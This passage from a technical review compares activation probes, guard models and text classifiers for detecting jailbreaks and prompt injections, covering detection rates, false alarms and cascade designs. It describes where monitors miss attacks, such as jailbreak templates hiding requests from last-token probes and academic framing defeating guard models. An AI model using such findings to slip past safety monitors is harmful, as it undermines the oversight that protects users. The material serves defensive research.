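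A two-layer neural network, which is more flexible than a linear probe, had a held-out AUROC of 0.841, well below the linear probe's. Sparse autoencoder features scored 0.838 on Llama, in line with Rahman's results. On Gemma 3 27B, however, they had higher held-out accuracy than raw activations (76% versus 68%), so raw activations aren't always the better input.

This test can still overstate how well a probe generalizes if the held-out dataset resembles one used in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and the probe classified 71% of them correctly when it trained on one and was tested on the other. When Fomin held out both, accuracy fell to 45%.

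### The held-out probe against text detectors

Fomin compared this probe with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B used as a prompted monitor. The detectors had different false-positive rates at the two thresholds that Zenity Labs published. The paper also sets the probe's threshold to match each text detector in turn.

| False-positive rate | Detector | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in emails, code and tables | Password extraction |
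|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At the strictest setting, the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe. It also caught more injections, although Fomin writes in his introduction that probes outperform all three text detectors on such attacks at matched false-positive rates. Prompt Guard 2 may have scored perfectly on password extraction simply by flagging the system message about a secret password that all those prompts share. The dataset has no harmless prompts to test this.

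The probe outperformed Llama Guard most clearly on injections and extraction, which Llama Guard was not built to detect. The probe also caught almost twice as many jailbreaks, but it missed over a third of the plain harmful requests, while Llama Guard missed fewer than 3%.

The probe beat the prompted version of the same Llama model by less than three points on jailbreaks. Its lead on injections was much larger, but depended on the wording of the prompted model's instructions. In a smaller test with injections and harmless prompts, four sets of instructions caught 11%, 24%, 46% and 93% of the injections, with false-positive rates of 1.4%, 0.5%, 3.5% and 18.9%. The probe caught 68% with a false-positive rate of 3.4%. Fomin did not repeat this test with jailbreaks. He also evaluated each set of instructions at a single fixed setting, although he could have varied the threshold using the probability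 of the verdict word.

The probe also had a training advantage over the off-the-shelf text detectors. It had not seen the test dataset, but it had learned Zenity's broad notion of "malicious" from the other datasets. A small text classifier that ProtectAI had fine-tuned to detect prompt injections shows how much training can matter. It caught 73.6% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 4.2%, compared with 68.0% at 6.5% for the probe. The classifier missed every plain harmful request, and its training data may overlap with the test sets, but the result still makes it hard to argue that detecting unseen jailbreaks requires activations. Zenity Labs considers the probe's false-positive rate too high for use on its own and recommends it as one part of a cascade.

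### What a probe learns from narrow training data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that probes learn superficial patterns in the text and not whether the content is harmful. Their probe is a support vector machine that classifies the last token's activation at the last layer. They used at most 500 prompts from each dataset.

Each probe was trained on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on other prompts from the same two sources. The probes did much worse on new harmful datasets, catching between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench prompts and between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench prompts across seven models from 4 to 72 billion parameters. Detection did not consistently improve with model size.

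The choice of training data probably explains much of this collapse. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe can do well in training by separating questions from instructions, but it will then classify an instruction to build a weapon as harmless. Consistent with this, six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly, a harmless dataset with many questions.

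To see how far surface cues alone can go, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_j n_j \log\frac{P(w_j\mid\text{harmful})}{P(w_j\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of times the word or phrase $w_j$ appears in the prompt $x$. Each occurrence adds a fixed amount of evidence, whatever the context. This classifier's accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and mostly exceeded 95%, so vocabulary is nearly enough to tell these datasets apart. But the test used only sources that were also in the training data. It doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words, or that word counts would do as well or as badly as the probes on new datasets.

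The next, more direct experiment used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each malicious prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request for a bomb became a request for bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites. (The paper reports this as accuracies of 8% to 37%, where every error is a false alarm.) GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless rewrites to remove the original sentence patterns, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning ways of phrasing a request. They do not report testing rephrased harmful requests, which a probe that relies on phrasing should miss.

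The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include one about killing a Python process.

The failures remained when Wang and colleagues repeated parts of the study with other layers, with logistic regression and a small neural network, and with base models without chat training. Even at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine the tokens, a probe separated the training sources with 94% to 98% accuracy, which is good evidence that the task was too easy.

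Wang and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that a probe learns whatever most easily separates its two training sets. This is narrower than their conclusion that superficial learning is inherent to probing. Their probes never saw a harmless prompt phrased like a harmful one, so nothing in training discouraged them from relying on phrasing. The natural remedy would be to add the rewritten prompts to the harmless training data, but the paper reports no such test. Broader training data seems to help. On the same Llama model, Fomin's held-out probe caught 91% of AdvBench, compared with 42% and 15% for Wang and colleagues' two probes. Lin and colleagues' Alert, which also classifies activations, flagged only about 8% of harmless XSTest prompts written to match harmful ones in structure.

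The last experiment compares probes with prompted monitors. Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, so the models can make a distinction that the probes on their activations missed. The paper gives no such scores for the rewritten prompts or XSTest, where the difficulty is avoiding false alarms. The harmful prompts are also mostly plain requests rather than jailbreaks, of which Fomin's prompted Llama model caught only 60%.

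### Why a probe on the last token misses jailbreaks

Results can also depend heavily on which token a probe reads. In Fomin's tests, moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the last token before the answer raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of prompt injections in emails.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examines how last-token probes fail when a harmful request sits inside a jailbreak template. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a 2025 system that uses a probe on the last prompt token to decide whether to activate a refusal module. Each probe compresses the activation vector to 64 numbers and classifies the result. Doda trained the probes only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, both alone and wrapped in templates. A second detector, which uses the whole prompt,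 had the same training data.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe: plain requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Last-token probe: wrapped requests caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Last-token probe: harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Trajectory model: wrapped requests caught | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Trajectory model: harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

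The last-token probes also caught at least 99.2% of AdvBench and 96.2% of HarmBench, though they were trained on neither. This is further evidence that the near-total failures in *False Sense of Security* came from the training data and not from probing itself. The probes' trouble with wrapped requests must therefore come from the wrapping. Widening the probe from 64 numbers to 1,024 did not reliably help. Detection rose by six points on Llama, barely changed on Mistral and fell by eight points on OLMo.

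Doda next measured how much of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts a probe can register at all. The probe's first layer is a matrix $W$ with 64 rows, so the probe responds only to the part of a vector that lies in the space those rows span. For a direction $d$, that share is

$$E_W(d) = \frac{\|\Pi_W\, d\|^2}{\|d\|^2}$$

where $\Pi_W$ projects onto that space. In a model of width 4,096, a random direction would have a share of about 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The direction from harmless to plain harmful prompts had a share of 9% to 13%, while the direction from harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks had only 2.4% to 3.5%. So the missed jailbreaks do differ from harmless prompts, but mostly in ways the probe ignores. The finding is partly circular, since missed jailbreaks are by definition the ones that the probe scored like harmless prompts.

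Doda tested whether the probe could detect the missed jailbreaks at tokens before the last one by running it on every token. The exact wording of the original request could be found inside the template in 279 cases, which cover only 35% to 55% of each model's misses. In all 279, at least one token of the request scored above the threshold. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

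However, taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt fails as a detector, because it flagged every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak. On Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998, so a high score within a harmful request doesn't show that the probe recognised harm there. Doda does not report scores for harmless requests inside the same templates, which would settle whether it did.

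This overflagging has at least two possible causes. The probe learned only from last tokens, so its scores on other tokens may be meaningless, and taking the maximum selects the worst of them. A false-positive rate of exactly 100% also suggests something common to all prompts may trigger the probe, such as the opening tokens of the chat format. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so these opening tokens have the same activations in every prompt.

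The trajectory model uses the pattern over all the user's tokens. Doda reduced each token's hidden state to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, then fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful and one to harmless training prompts. Each assumes that a prompt moves between two hidden states with fixed probabilities and that each state produces vectors around its own centre. For a sequence of reduced vectors $z_1$ to $z_T$, the score is

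$$s = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{P_1(z_1,\dots,z_T)}{P_0(z_1,\dots,z_T)}$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability of the sequence under the harmful model and $P_0$ is its probability under the harmless one, so a positive score means the prompt looks more like the harmful training prompts. The threshold came from the training data. The trajectory model caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks the probe missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo, and it raised fewer false alarms on XSTest.

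But XSTest prompts are short and plain. None of the harmless test prompts uses a jailbreak template, so the trajectory model may be reacting to the template rather than the request. Doda also did not compare the model with a probe trained on the average of all tokens, so it is unclear whether token order matters. The paper presents the model as a diagnostic, not a finished detector.

### Trained pooling and an added instruction

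A probe that learns during training how to combine tokens avoids the flaw in taking the maximum of last-token scores. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained several such pooling probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, again leaving out one dataset at a time. One of them, the multi-max probe, relies on the highest-scoring tokens and had an average AUROC between 0.908 and 0.956, depending on the model and layer. Using the highest-scoring tokens can therefore work when the probe is trained that way.

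David and Fomin mainly study a different remedy. They append a 29-token instruction to the user's message that tells the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. A linear probe reads the last token of the instruction, and the system then discards the instruction and answers the user normally. For a 1,000-token prompt, this adds roughly 3% to the compute needed to process it, which is far more than an ordinary linear probe adds but much less than most second models would. The table gives the results for WildJailbreak, the larger of their two jailbreak sets.

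| Protected model | AUROC, without / with instruction | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-positive rate, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.917 / 0.961 | 18.0% / 42.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.954 / 0.958 | 12.4% / 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.960 / 0.974 | 7.8% / 35.3% |

On Gemma, the plain probe had an AUROC of 0.960 but missed 92% of the jailbreaks. Even with the instruction, all three probes missed most of them.

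Asking the model to sort inputs into meaningless classes "A" and "B" raised the average AUROC about as much as naming the real classes. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the share of attacks the probe caught on Llama was 8 points lower with the A/B instruction than with no instruction, and 20 points higher with the real classes. David and Fomin argue that the A/B result partly answers *False Sense of Security*, because the gain in AUROC doesn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction. But every prompt gets the same instruction, so the result can't show whether the probe relies on trigger words in the prompt itself.

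### Guard models on new prompts

Guard models, like probes, can lose accuracy on new data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as academic research or company business. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points.

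However, the public group includes at least 500 harmless prompts, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, so a guard model that rarely flags anything would also show a large drop. This difference explains only part of Qwen3Guard's result, because by Young's figures it caught at least 83% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the guard models' training data. The new prompts may also be harder, or fall outside some guards' definitions of harm. With so few new prompts, the result is only a rough indication.

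Young also found that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard sometimes produced harmful content instead of a verdict, a failure that isn't possible with a probe.

None of these studies trains a probe and a text classifier on the same datasets and then tests both on an unseen one, which would be needed to tell whether a weakness is specific to probes or shared by trained classifiers in general. Fomin tested probes and guard models on the same prompts, but measured the drop in performance from familiar to unseen sources only for activation-based classifiers. Young tested only guard models. The prompted models in the study by Wang and colleagues had no training examples from which to learn a misleading pattern. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same few hundred prompts might well have failed as badly as the probes did.

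In Doda's comparison, the last-token probe and the trajectory model learned from the same prompts and the same protected models, so the difference in their detection rates must come from how they read and classify the hidden states. The last-token probe therefore misses at least some jailbreaks because of its design, and a better way of reading the same activations could catch them.

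## Anthropic's comparisons of probes with classifiers of different sizes

Anthropic has twice compared probes with text classifiers of several sizes, training them all on data written to the same definition of harm and testing them at low false-positive rates. The public studies lack such a comparison. Anthropic's results indicate roughly how large a separate classifier must be before it catches more attacks than a probe.

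In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues classified prompts about biological weapons. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which a probe scores the whole exchange while the model is still answering.

### Three probes and a retrained layer

The 2025 study covers only prompt classifiers. These process the same text as the protected model, so the two can share computation, and prompts make up most of the tokens a service handles. All the detectors were trained on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, many of them rewritten using jailbreak templates, ciphers or other languages.

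The mean probe averages the activations of all tokens at one layer and applies a linear classifier to the result. The moving-average probe has the same kind of trained weights but applies them to each token separately, then smooths the token scores:

$$s_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,m_{t-1}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t\, m_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and $m_0$ is 0. In the earlier example, the mean probe passes a 5,000-token prompt because only 50 tokens have a logit of 6 and the rest have −2. If those 50 tokens are consecutive, the moving average is 0.12 before the harmful passage and reaches 0.97 after five tokens of it. A single token with a logit of 6 would raise it only to 0.56, so such a spike would not cross a high threshold.

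The suffix probe appends an instruction of about 90 words to the prompt. The study's prompted baseline uses the same instruction to make the protected model its own monitor. The instruction ends with an unfinished answer, and the probe always reads its last token, where the model needs the relevant information to complete the answer. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) calls this kind of method "prompted probing". David and Fomin's 29-token instruction works in much the same way.

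For the fourth detector, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied the last layer of the protected model and fine-tuned the copy to complete the same suffix with "harmful" or "not". The original model is unchanged, and both versions share the computation of all earlier layers. Unlike a linear probe, the retrained layer has its own attention step and can learn to combine information from different tokens.

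### A score for low false-positive rates

To compare the detectors, the study uses log-space AUROC, the area under the curve of true-positive rates when the false-positive rate is on a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 10%:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} \text{TPR}\left(10^{u}\right)\,du$$

Here $\text{TPR}(10^u)$ is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of $10^u$. Dividing by 2, the length of the interval, gives a perfect detector a score of 1. Random guessing scores about 0.02, compared with 0.5 on the ordinary AUROC.

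Log-space AUROC separates the two invented detectors described earlier, which both have an ordinary AUROC of 0.99. The detector that ranks 1% of harmless inputs above every attack scores 0.50, and the one that catches 98% of attacks with no false alarms scores 0.98. However, the detector that scores 0.50 catches no attacks at false-positive rates below 1%. Half of the score's weight is on rates between 1% and 10%, so a detector can have a respectable log-space AUROC and still perform poorly at 0.1%.

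About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biological questions in various disguises, only some of which also appeared in training. The other 2,500 were prompts that human red-teamers had used against Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers and that had drawn answers the output classifier judged harmful. The harmless prompts include OR-Bench, whose alarming wording makes false positives more common than they would be in ordinary traffic.

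### Where each detector falls on the scale

The baselines were four smaller text classifiers, which use 0.6% to 25% of the protected model's compute, and a fine-tuned classifier as large as the protected model.

| Detector | Added compute, share of protected model | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
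| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About equal to the 25% classifier |

The mean and moving-average probes differ so much that "a linear probe" is not a meaningful entry on this scale without its pooling method. Both learn from averaged activations. Changing how the probe combines the tokens at test time was enough to lift it past classifiers that cost 0.6% and 2% of the protected model. (In their summary, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the better probes level with the 2% classifier, a little lower than in their results.)

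Three of the compute figures are only illustrative, and 0.1% is surely far too high for the probes, since even an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B needs only about 0.001% of the model's compute. At 3%, the suffix probe uses about as much compute as a separate classifier that detects equally well, because the protected model has to process the added instruction. This can also delay the answer, as happens with the retrained layer, while a small separate classifier can run in parallel.

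Retraining a single layer gives the best performance for its compute in the study, provided the compute it actually needs is close to the illustrative figure. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve on retraining one, and the differences among these versions were no larger than those between training runs. All of them performed slightly worse than the fully fine-tuned classifier.

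A text classifier as large as the protected model and trained on the same examples does at least as well as any detector that reuses the protected model's activations. This comparison therefore gives no evidence that the probes use information a text classifier of equal size would miss. The probes' advantage is that they reuse activations the protected model has already computed.

A large model seems to help with unfamiliar prompts. The partly retrained classifiers had losses similar to those of much smaller models on data like the training set, but the smaller models did far worse on the actual test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that the larger underlying model generalises better. Anyone comparing these detectors by validation loss would have badly underrated the partly retrained classifiers.

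None of the attacks targeted the probes. The red-teamers attacked Claude 3.5 models without access to the new detectors, which run on Claude 3 Sonnet models. An attacker who adapted to a probe might defeat it more easily than a separate model, partly because the probe depends on the model under attack. The selection of attacks may also have favored the probes. A red-team prompt could draw a harmful answer only if it had passed the input classifier then in place, a fine-tuned text classifier trained on similar data. Such prompts could be harder for the text baselines than for a probe. That would affect at most 2,500 of the 6,500 harmful prompts, and the study doesn't show how large the effect is.

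### The 2025 detectors as a first stage

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used each detector as the first stage of a cascade, with the full-size classifier as the second. A prompt that scores below the first threshold counts as harmless, and the second stage decides the rest. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, they calculate the cost from harmless prompts alone:

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

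where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second.

The moving-average probe and the retrained layer were the best first stages. With either one, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the full-size classifier on everything, without a significant loss of detection. The retrained layer generally detected more, but the moving-average probe was better when the budget was below 5% of the protected model's compute. Under the illustrative compute figures, such a budget would allow 4.9% of harmless prompts to go to the second stage with the probe, but only 0.75% with the retrained layer, which would use most of the budget itself.

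In some settings, the cascade had a slightly higher log-space AUROC than the full-size classifier. This can happen if the two stages make different mistakes, because the first can then clear harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this gain on a fixed test set may not hold against an attacker, who only has to get a harmful prompt past the weaker stage.

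Their cascade also discarded the first stage's score once it passed a prompt to the second stage. They suggested combining the two stages' scores instead, and the 2026 paper does so.

### Training a probe to score an unfinished answer

The moving-average probe of 2025 has an awkward mismatch, since it learns from averages over whole prompts but has to score single tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training to fit the task. Their probe joins the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector $h_t$ and computes a logit $z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$ at each token. They then average the logits over a sliding window of the last $M$ tokens:

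$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16$$

If one token in a 16-token window has a logit of 6 and the other fifteen have logits of −2, the average is −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18. The probability reaches 0.5 when four of the tokens have a logit of 6.

Smoothing does not solve the problem of the labels. Each training exchange has a single label, but the probe must output a score before it has the rest of the exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage about how laboratories grow bacteria. One then turns to weapons and the other does not. Activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so they are identical throughout the shared passage, and the probe must give both exchanges the same probability $q$ there. For each position in the passage, ordinary cross-entropy adds

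$$-\log q - \log(1-q)$$

to the loss. This sum is smallest at $q = 0.5$, where it equals 1.39. The correct verdict on the passage is a value near 0, but $q = 0.02$ costs 3.93. Training would therefore push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for perfectly innocent openings.

To avoid this, the new loss gives each position a weight that grows with the probe's own score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} a_t\, \ell\left(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\right), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

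Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy at one position, $y$ is the label of the whole exchange, and the weights $a_t$ add up to 1. A very large $\tau$ makes all weights equal, while a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. Anthropic used $\tau = 1$. The following invented exchanges, each with 120 scored positions, show the effect.

| Exchange | Window logits | Ordinary average loss | Weighted loss |
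|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful after a harmless opening | 100 at −4, 20 at 4 | 3.35 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, scored correctly | 120 at −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, with a brief false alarm | 110 at −4, 10 at 4 | 0.35 | 4.00 |

In the harmful exchange, the first 100 positions have less than 0.2% of the total weight, so scoring them as harmless barely raises the probe's loss. The false alarm in the last row is too short to have much effect on an ordinary average, but the weighted loss penalizes it heavily. This suits a streaming detector, because one flag is enough to cut off the answer.

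When running the probe, Anthropic replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average of the logits, which requires storing one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

### The test on red-team exchanges

Anthropic trained the probe on about a quarter of the data used for its exchange classifiers, and more examples didn't improve it. The labels were probabilities produced by a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Ordinary yes-or-no labels worked about as well, so the probe's results don't seem to depend on that classifier.

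Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the probe with two exchange classifiers that read the text. They fine-tuned the small classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the extra-small one from an internal model about a third of Haiku's size. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then tested it on the roughly 7,000 human red-team exchanges introduced earlier. The exchanges came from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, and the team truncated each exchange at 20,000 tokens.

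The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the extra-small classifier and slightly more than the one built on Haiku 4.5. That is about 100 exchanges, and a difference of 0.2 percentage points is only 14. Many of these exchanges are probably variants of the same attack, so small differences in miss rate are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

The result looks considerably stronger than the 2025 one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the overhead of guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 25%. If Haiku 4.5 is similar in size relative to Sonnet 4, the better probes now perform just below a 25% classifier, up from somewhere between the 2% and 9% classifiers. However, Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, and the newer test covers exchanges instead of prompts, so the two scales may not be comparable.

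Experiments that removed parts of the method suggest that the new training was important. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe with neither the sliding window nor the weighted loss. Either change alone helped, and both together worked best. The weighted loss also worked better than the one used for the original output classifier, which gradually shifts to the highest score so far. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that when only the maximum counts, training can adjust the probe through only one position, which makes learning less reliable. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, while much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through.

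The probe also had a higher attack success rate when it read only every second or every fourth layer than when it read all of them. SIREN also gained from joining layers, but the probe here is linear, so a nonlinear network cannot explain its improvement.

As in 2025, the attacks had not been developed against these probes. When the probe and the text classifiers were set to the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Scientists are the legitimate users most likely to suffer from false alarms by a detector of chemical and biological misuse, and WildChat, a general sample of chatbot conversations, contains few of them.

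### Averaging a probe with a classifier

The probe proved more useful in combination with a text classifier than as a replacement for one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues took a weighted average of two detectors' logits,

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

and reset the threshold so that the pair again refused 0.1% of WildChat. The probe combined with the small classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. It also beat the combination of the small and extra-small classifiers, which costs more to run and improved only modestly on its members.

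They chose $\alpha$ for each pair to minimise attack success on the test set itself, which favours every ensemble over the single detectors. This hardly matters for the ensemble of the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

The gain presumably comes from the detectors making different errors. To check, the team ranked the red-team exchanges by each detector's score and computed the Spearman correlation between rankings, which is 1 if two detectors order the exchanges identically and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The probe agreed less with the small classifier than the two text classifiers agreed with each other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probe uses signals that complement those of the text classifiers.

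The comparisons are weaker evidence that these signals exist only in the protected model's activations, because the probe and the text classifiers differ in underlying model size, loss and classifier form as well as input. A text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 might complement the small classifier just as well. Such a classifier would have little practical value for an operator, though, since it would cost about as much to run as the protected model.

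The team also built a cascade in which the probe scores every exchange and the small classifier runs only when the probe's score passes a threshold. When both run, the final score is the average of their logits. On the red-team data, this cascade let through fewer attacks than the small classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the compute.

Since the probe uses almost no compute, a hundredfold reduction in compute means that only about 1% of the traffic reached the small classifier. In Anthropic's later trial on live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, which by the same arithmetic would give an 18-fold reduction. The hundredfold figure is relative to running the small classifier on everything, which few operators with a working cascade would do.

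The role of the probe experiments changed between versions of the paper. In the abstract on the ICLR conference page, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the production system as two text classifiers run in sequence, and the probes as a final exploration. The abstract in the published proceedings includes the probe and its ensemble in the production system.

### False alarms on biology and chemistry

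*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Anthropic co-authors, examines why such probes flag harmless science. The paper reports that the softmax weighting lets a few high-scoring tokens dominate the decision, so a probe can respond to the name of a pathogen and give too little weight to what the user wants to do with it. He, Sel and colleagues argue that data alone won't remove the problem, because the training data already contained many harmless conversations about biology.

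They trained probes on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For chemical weapons, they tested the same 895 red-team attacks against several sets of harmless inputs, which makes the effect of the harmless set easy to see. The table gives log-space AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B for Anthropic's sliding-window probe and for a modified version called SC-TopK.

| Harmless inputs | Anthropic's probe | SC-TopK |
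|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions in science | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| WildChat, topics other than chemistry | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| GPQA science questions | 75.7% | 81.2% |
| WildChat, chemistry | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Anthropic's probe scored 20 points lower when the WildChat conversations were about chemistry than when they were about other topics, although the attacks were the same. A threshold set on general conversations could produce far more false alarms for chemists. Scientific vocabulary alone doesn't explain the low score, because the probe had almost no trouble with exam questions. Real users' chemistry questions may more often resemble requests for practical help.

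SC-TopK changes how the training combines the windows. It averages the eight highest window scores and applies the loss once to the result:

$$z^{*} = \frac{\bar z_{(1)} + \bar z_{(2)} + \dots + \bar z_{(8)}}{8}$$

where $\bar z_{(1)}$ is the highest window score in the exchange, $\bar z_{(2)}$ the second highest, and so on. For harmless exchanges, a second term penalises large differences among the high window scores. He and colleagues intend this to make the probe require evidence from several places before it flags an exchange.

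The formula doesn't quite require that, because neighbouring windows overlap and each token appears in up to 16 of them. If one token has a logit of 46 and those around it have −2, each of the 16 windows that contain it averages 1. A single token can therefore account for all eight of the highest window scores. The method may still help by spreading the training signal more evenly, but it doesn't rule out reliance on a single keyword.

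In chemistry, SC-TopK improved modestly on Anthropic's probe. Averaged over seven harmless sets, the gain was 2.8 points on both Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and 1.7 on Gemma 2. On Llama, SC-TopK's standard deviation was 2.6 points, about as large as the gain. One of the seven sets contains only 50 inputs, so its smallest possible false-positive rate above zero is 2%. About two thirds of the log-space score on that set depends on the single harmless input with the highest score.

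In biology, the gains were sometimes much larger, but harmless conversations remained difficult to classify. On Llama, SC-TopK scored 96.0% on a set He and colleagues made by combining Anthropic's 7,000 red-team exchanges with ordinary WildChat conversations. It scored 68.3% on a separate collection of acceptable and unacceptable biology conversations. The best of the other pooling methods they list for that test reached 53.5%. He and colleagues acknowledge that performance still gets worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

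### A text classifier on the same model

He and colleagues also come close to directly comparing classifiers that use activations with classifiers that use text. They fine-tuned each of the open models into a text classifier for the same task, using LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The probe and the text classifier therefore use underlying models of the same size. The scores are again log-space AUROC, on Llama 3.1 8B.

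| Task | SC-TopK probe | Fine-tuned text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 82.15% | 82.40% |
| Chemical weapons | 76.33% | 66.39% |
| General high-stakes conversations | 66.50% | 74.00% |

The last task covers high-stakes conversations, such as medical ones, so its result is weak evidence about jailbreaks. On the two weapons tasks, the probe tied the LoRA classifier once and beat it once. This is a good result for the probe, which adds almost no computation, while the LoRA classifier needs its own pass through an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper's comparison of trainable parameters, 262,000 for the probe and about 90 million for LoRA, greatly understates this difference in compute.

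The probe's 10-point lead in chemistry is not robust, because it depends on which activations the probe reads. Most probes read a running vector, to which each layer adds the outputs of its attention step and its small neural network. He and colleagues instead read one of these outputs directly, choosing whichever performed better on each task. For chemistry on Llama, a probe reading the network's output scored 12 points higher on the test sets than one reading the running vector. With the running vector, the probe would have scored about 64%, slightly below the text classifier.

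The chemistry scores are also inconsistent. The probe's results on the seven separate test sets average 81.7%, but the comparison with the text classifier gives 76.3%, so the two averages must come from different calculations. The text classifiers may also have performed below their potential. They were trained for one pass through the data, and fine-tuning all their weights gave worse results than LoRA in every comparison, possibly because the settings were poorly chosen. Together with the full-size classifier of 2025, the evidence suggests that text classifiers and activation-based detectors perform about equally when the underlying models are the same size.

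### Requests in code

When a request is written in cipher, access to the protected model's activations could do more than save compute, because a probe can rely on that model to decode the request. He et al. tested this with five ciphers, including one that swaps neighbouring letters and one that replaces letters with numbers. They trained the probe on the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model to understand each cipher and left the probe unchanged.

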